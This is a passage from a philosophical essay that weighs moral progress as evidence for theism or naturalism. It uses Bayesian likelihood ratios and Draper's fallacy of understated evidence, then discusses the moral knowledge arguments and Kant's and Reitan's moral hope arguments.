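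Suppose that someone thinks progress of some kind had an 80 percent chance of occurring if theism is true and a 40 percent chance if naturalism is true. On this evidence alone, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of theism. She then asks how likely progress was to be so late, uneven and costly, given that it occurred. She gives this a 10 percent chance on theism, because a good God could have spared the victims, and a 50 percent chance on naturalism, because the powerful seldom give up their advantages quickly. The ratio for this part is 0.2. To find the probability of the whole history on each view, she multiplies:

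Theism: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Naturalism: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

Combined ratio: 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.4

If she began at 50 percent for each view, her probability for theism would fall to about 29 percent. If she had stopped after the first part, it would have risen to 67 percent.

Stopping there would commit what the American philosopher Paul Draper calls the fallacy of understated evidence. As Secular Frontier's *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism* (2011) explains, this means citing a general fact that favours theism while ignoring more specific facts about the same subject that favour naturalism. For example, intelligent life may be more likely to exist if there is a God, but Draper thinks we should also consider that the universe isn't teeming with life. He also points out that although God might be expected to create beings who can make moral choices, many conditions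 severely limit people's freedom to make them.

A naturalist can make the same mistake in reverse. If she considered only how late progress came and how much suffering it involved, she would put the probability of theism at about 17 percent. Other details could favour theism. For example, Quakers organised some of the first lasting campaigns against slavery. If religious leadership of this kind was 1.5 times as likely on theism, the combined ratio would rise to 0.6 and the probability of theism to about 38 percent. But slaveholders also quoted the Bible, and a theist who counted the Quakers' campaigns as evidence would have to count that as well.

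The result depends heavily on the numbers, as a few changes show. Each pair lists the probability given theism first, then the probability given naturalism.

| Assumption | Progress at all | Late, uneven and costly, given progress | Combined ratio | Theism, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% |
| God may well want slow growth | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
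| Unguided progress is very unlikely | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| God would probably make people good from the start | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 13% |

Someone convinced by the Moral Progress Approach might choose the second row, and someone convinced by Lowder the fourth. The third row would suit someone who thinks, contrary to Wright, that natural causes rarely make societies kinder. The calculation doesn't settle who is right, but it shows which estimates they disagree about. The original figure of 0.8 for progress on theism is generous, because it assumes that God would rather have people improve than begin well.

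A theist may object that she never believed in just any perfect creator. She believes in one who wants people to grow slowly, and he would make a slow history much more likely. Suppose that she gives slow, costly progress a 40 percent chance if God has this aim and a 2.5 percent chance if he doesn't. If only a fifth of theism's probability belongs to the version with this aim once we know that progress occurred, the average is:

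0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10

Suppose a theist raises the probability of moral progress from 0.10 to 0.40 by adopting a more specific belief. She then has to start with only a fifth of the probability that theism had. Naturalists could likewise adopt Thomas Nagel's suggestion that nature has a built-in tendency to produce minds and value. This would make moral progress more likely without a God, but they too would have to accept a lower starting probability.

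### What progress adds to the argument from moral knowledge

Some theists argue for God's existence from the fact that people know any moral truths at all. Swinburne notes that many animals help one another without moral beliefs, so natural selection could have made people cooperative without giving them any idea of right and wrong. He thinks that moral awareness is more likely if God exists, but that it gives theism only modest support by itself.

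A stronger version of the argument draws on the work of the philosopher Sharon Street, though she didn't intend it to be used this way. She argues that natural selection shaped people's values without regard to any moral truth independent of human attitudes, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched such a truth. Street concludes that moral truth depends on human attitudes. Theists such as Mark Linville and Angus Ritchie instead hold that moral truth is independent and argue that God explains how people came to know it. A recent essay, *The Argument from Moral Knowledge and Agency*, adds that people are moved by what they judge to be right, and that nature could easily have produced creatures who recognised moral truths but didn't care about them.

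These arguments would work just as well without moral progress, if people had known the same few moral truths since the Stone Age. Progress adds evidence that people can correct their moral mistakes, which a theist would expect if God gave them a reliable moral sense. But progress also implies that there were mistakes to correct, and these were enormous and lasted for most of history. Recent improvement is therefore only weak evidence that God gave people such a sense.

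A theist can say that God gave people the ability to learn about morality rather than the answers, which would explain both the mistakes and the corrections. A naturalist can say almost the same about evolution giving people a general ability to reason. Progress therefore makes it more plausible that people have some moral knowledge, as these arguments assume, but less plausible that a perfect being designed their moral sense to be reliable from the start.

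### Hope without proof

Kant's moral argument for God doesn't depend on any of these probabilities. He holds that a moral person must aim at a world in which the virtuous are happy, which he calls the highest good. To aim at it, that person must assume it is possible. But in the natural world, people who ignore morality often prosper. Kant concludes that the highest good is possible only if a moral being is responsible for nature, so people who try to be moral must assume that such a being exists. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he calls God's existence a postulate, meaning something we must rationally assume for the sake of acting morally, although we can't prove it theoretically.

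In *The Moral Hope Argument*, Reitan (2025) raises an objection that he connects with Aristotle. If virtue is the most important part of happiness, virtuous people already have most of what they need to be happy. Better laws and medicine might supply the rest, so a person could aim at the highest good by trusting in human progress, without assuming that God exists.

This is a good objection when applied to people who will live in the improved society. It fails for an enslaved man who died on a sugar plantation in 1780, since no later reform can make him happy. If the highest good has to include him, progress can't bring it about. This explains why someone might think human progress is not enough to hope for, though it doesn't show that God exists.

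Reitan claims less than Kant does. He defends the "ethico-religious hope" that reality is, at the deepest level, on the side of moral goodness. He admits that the world we experience doesn't provide compelling evidence for this, and argues only that one reasonable person may choose to believe it and another may decline.

Reitan takes the outline of his argument from the American philosopher William James. James thought that people may let their hopes decide between two beliefs when the evidence can't settle the matter and the choice is "genuine". A choice is genuine if both options seem possible to the person, refusing to choose amounts in practice to choosing one of them, and a great deal depends on the result. Reitan adds that the hope must be morally harmless, because otherwise James's rule might allow a spiteful person to believe that his opponents will suffer forever. He thinks the ethico-religious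 hope passes this test, since it can encourage people to care about morality for its own sake and to keep going when opposed.

The God of this hope need not be all-powerful. Reitan gives the example of Zoroastrianism, in which a good creator struggles against an evil power and will eventually win. Suffering and the lateness of moral progress count less against such a God, because he may have been unable to prevent them. Reitan also considers a God who can't guarantee any particular outcome. Even then, he says, people who live morally would be in harmony with the deepest reality, and he thinks that harmony is worth having for its own sake.

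The argument's weakest point is the condition that the evidence can't settle the matter. Reitan tries to meet it by showing that nothing we know is logically incompatible with the hope. But winning the lottery is also logically compatible with everything we know, and a ticket holder still shouldn't believe that she will win. Someone who has weighed all the evidence and puts the chance that a good God exists at one in a thousand can't treat the question as open just because he hasn't ruled God out. Reitan's conclusion is much more reasonable for someone who thinks the evidence is fairly balanced.

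People can also hope without believing. A patient with a 30 percent chance of recovery can hope to get well, follow her treatment and make plans for next year without believing that she will probably recover. Reitan thinks that people who withhold belief in a moral order miss some of the meaning and optimism that believers have. That may be true of many people, but others have worked for justice all their lives without expecting a moral order to help them.

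Neither Kant's argument nor Reitan's depends on a record of moral progress. An enslaved woman in Jamaica in 1750 could see no sign that slavery would end, but Reitan's argument would have allowed her the same hope as anyone living today.
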